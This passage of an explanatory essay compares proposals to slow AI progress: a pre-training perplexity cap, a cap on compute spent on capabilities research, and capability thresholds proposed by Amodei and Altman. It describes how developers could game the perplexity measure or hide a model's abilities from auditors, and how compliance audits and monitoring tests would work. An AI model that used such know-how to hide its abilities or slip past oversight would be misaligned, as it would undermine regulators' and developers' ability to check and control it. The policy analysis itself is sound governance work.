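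Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that progress in prediction is "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge". In his view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring out what a large predictor can already do. If so, a limit on perplexity would eventually limit demonstrations too, since a model can't be made to show an ability it lacks. But nobody knows how much a given base model can be made to do, and results from the three years after GPT-4 suggest the answer is a great deal. Mowshowitz also doubts that the score of 0.76 explains the success in mathematics, since OpenAI was improving everything else at the same time.

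A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes calls perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. It may also be possible to compare companies, with some cooperation. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokens, and reported 0.819. For companies that split text differently, Microsoft suggested measuring the error per byte of text.

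On 2 December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In it, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought the limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow progress.

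Larsen and colleagues worry that companies could game log-perplexity as a measure of capability. A very capable model could avoid the letter Z entirely, giving zero probability to every token that contains it. If such a token appears in the test, the model's log-perplexity is infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from legitimate choices, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. An expensive inference run could help with such an audit, but an unexpectedly strong result would not prove that the developer had gamed the measure, because extra inference can also produce one from an honestly measured model.

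Post-training worries them for a similar reason. They find it plausible that companies could already build an AI researcher better than any human just by post-training existing base models. Such a system could most likely build smarter ones despite the cap. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would have to restrict more than perplexity.

Their remaining objection concerns unused progress, which they call an overhang. If companies kept finding better pre-training methods but couldn't use them, someone might steal the methods, or a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict research on pre-training algorithms as well. Pachocki's version creates somewhat less overhang because companies can continue post-training, which would also let them keep setting records with the models they have.

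Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as it stands, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Even a temporary delay gives safety researchers time, and companies could add limits on other kinds of progress after agreeing on a first standard.

### Capping the share of compute for capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from November 2026, directly covers inference inside a company. It calls for AI companies to record everything their chips do, publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and have an independent auditor check it. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

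They define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects". This includes experiments, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. They count evaluations as internal inference, which they divide into capabilities and safety parts. Compute used to serve customers is a separate category outside the cap, except where the company later trains on the outputs. These definitions give different results for different kinds of record-setting demonstration.

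| Demonstration | Category | Does it count towards the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests its own model at great cost and uses what it learns to improve later models | Internal inference for capabilities | Yes |
| A company runs the same test only for publicity | Internal inference | Unclear |
| A company trains its next model on the best answers | Data generation | Yes |
| A company trains a copy of its model on one hard problem, as with AlphaProof | Training, or internal inference for capabilities | Probably |
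| An outsider like Land rents the model | Serving customers | No, unless the company trains on the outputs |

The publicity case is unclear because the definitions use two standards. Compute counts as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, but internal inference counts as safety compute if it has no *significant* effect on them. Compute used for a benchmark could meet both definitions if the company learns a little about its model from the score. A strict reader might also count what rivals learn from the published result as an effect on capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit they can't give a crisp definition, but they think the exact one matters little as long as companies can't use supposedly harmless compute to make large gains in capabilities.

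Even when a demonstration counts toward the cap, the cap would hardly restrain it. A company with 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in two weeks at full speed. A 15% cap would leave 1.8 × 10^25 of that for capabilities, and all of OpenAI's o3-preview tests would use about one six-thousandth of this allowance, again assuming 100 billion weights. The tests would also be too small for the audit to detect. Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in a company's figures to about 6% even if the company tries to cheat, and these tests would be 0.0025% of the two-week total.

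The cap would matter more if a company used the demonstration to produce training data. Using o3-preview's larger budget on 100,000 problems would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the fortnight's allowance, and the company would have to give up other research. The proposal therefore restrains demonstrations roughly in proportion to how much they help a company build its next model, as long as that help requires a lot of compute.

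The proposal could make it easier for outsiders to set records. In one of its examples, pacing raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%. A company with the same number of chips would have about 2.7 times as much compute to rent out, probably at lower prices, and people like Land could buy more attempts. Dean and Larsen accept more use of existing models in exchange for slower work on their successors. This would not reassure someone who fears what existing models can already do with a large budget.

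### Limits based on capability

Both Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have proposed limits on what AI can do. Amodei wants the law to slow progress by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match, as WSOC-TV quotes him. He also considered limiting the compute that companies devote to improving capabilities, as Dean and Larsen propose, but prefers thresholds, which a qualified government agency would choose. His essay gives no values for these thresholds, according to Diario TI. He would apply the law only to frontier companies.

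A capability threshold could cover a costly demonstration, because the result may show that a model has crossed the threshold. But the agency would have to set an inference budget. If the threshold were completing the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview would have crossed it at the institute's usual budget of 100 million tokens, but not at 10 million.

It is also unclear what the agency could do about a model that crosses the threshold long after its release because someone has built a better harness. By then it would be too late to block the model's training. Diario TI reports that under Amodei's plan regulators could also block a company from using a model internally if the risk was unacceptable. That power would cover demonstrations by the developer. To stop an outsider who rents the model, regulators would have to restrict a product already on sale, and an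 outsider with a copy of the weights could continue anyway.

Altman's proposal is less specific. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's second essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and OpenAI wants the first test to focus on whether people can monitor the model. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

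OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and describes perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If the thresholds used perplexity alone, Altman's limit, like Pachocki's, would not account for inference. The other evaluations could account for it, but then the limit would also have to specify an inference budget and a harness for measuring a model "relative to people". Judged against OpenAI's estimate of human scores on a different set of the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort would count as worse than the average person in the standard harness and far better than the average person with OpenAI's own context management.

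Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete measure others could use. He acknowledges that securities law may have kept the company from publishing figures in the weeks after its stock-market listing. OpenAI has named a measure, but GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look almost the same on it.
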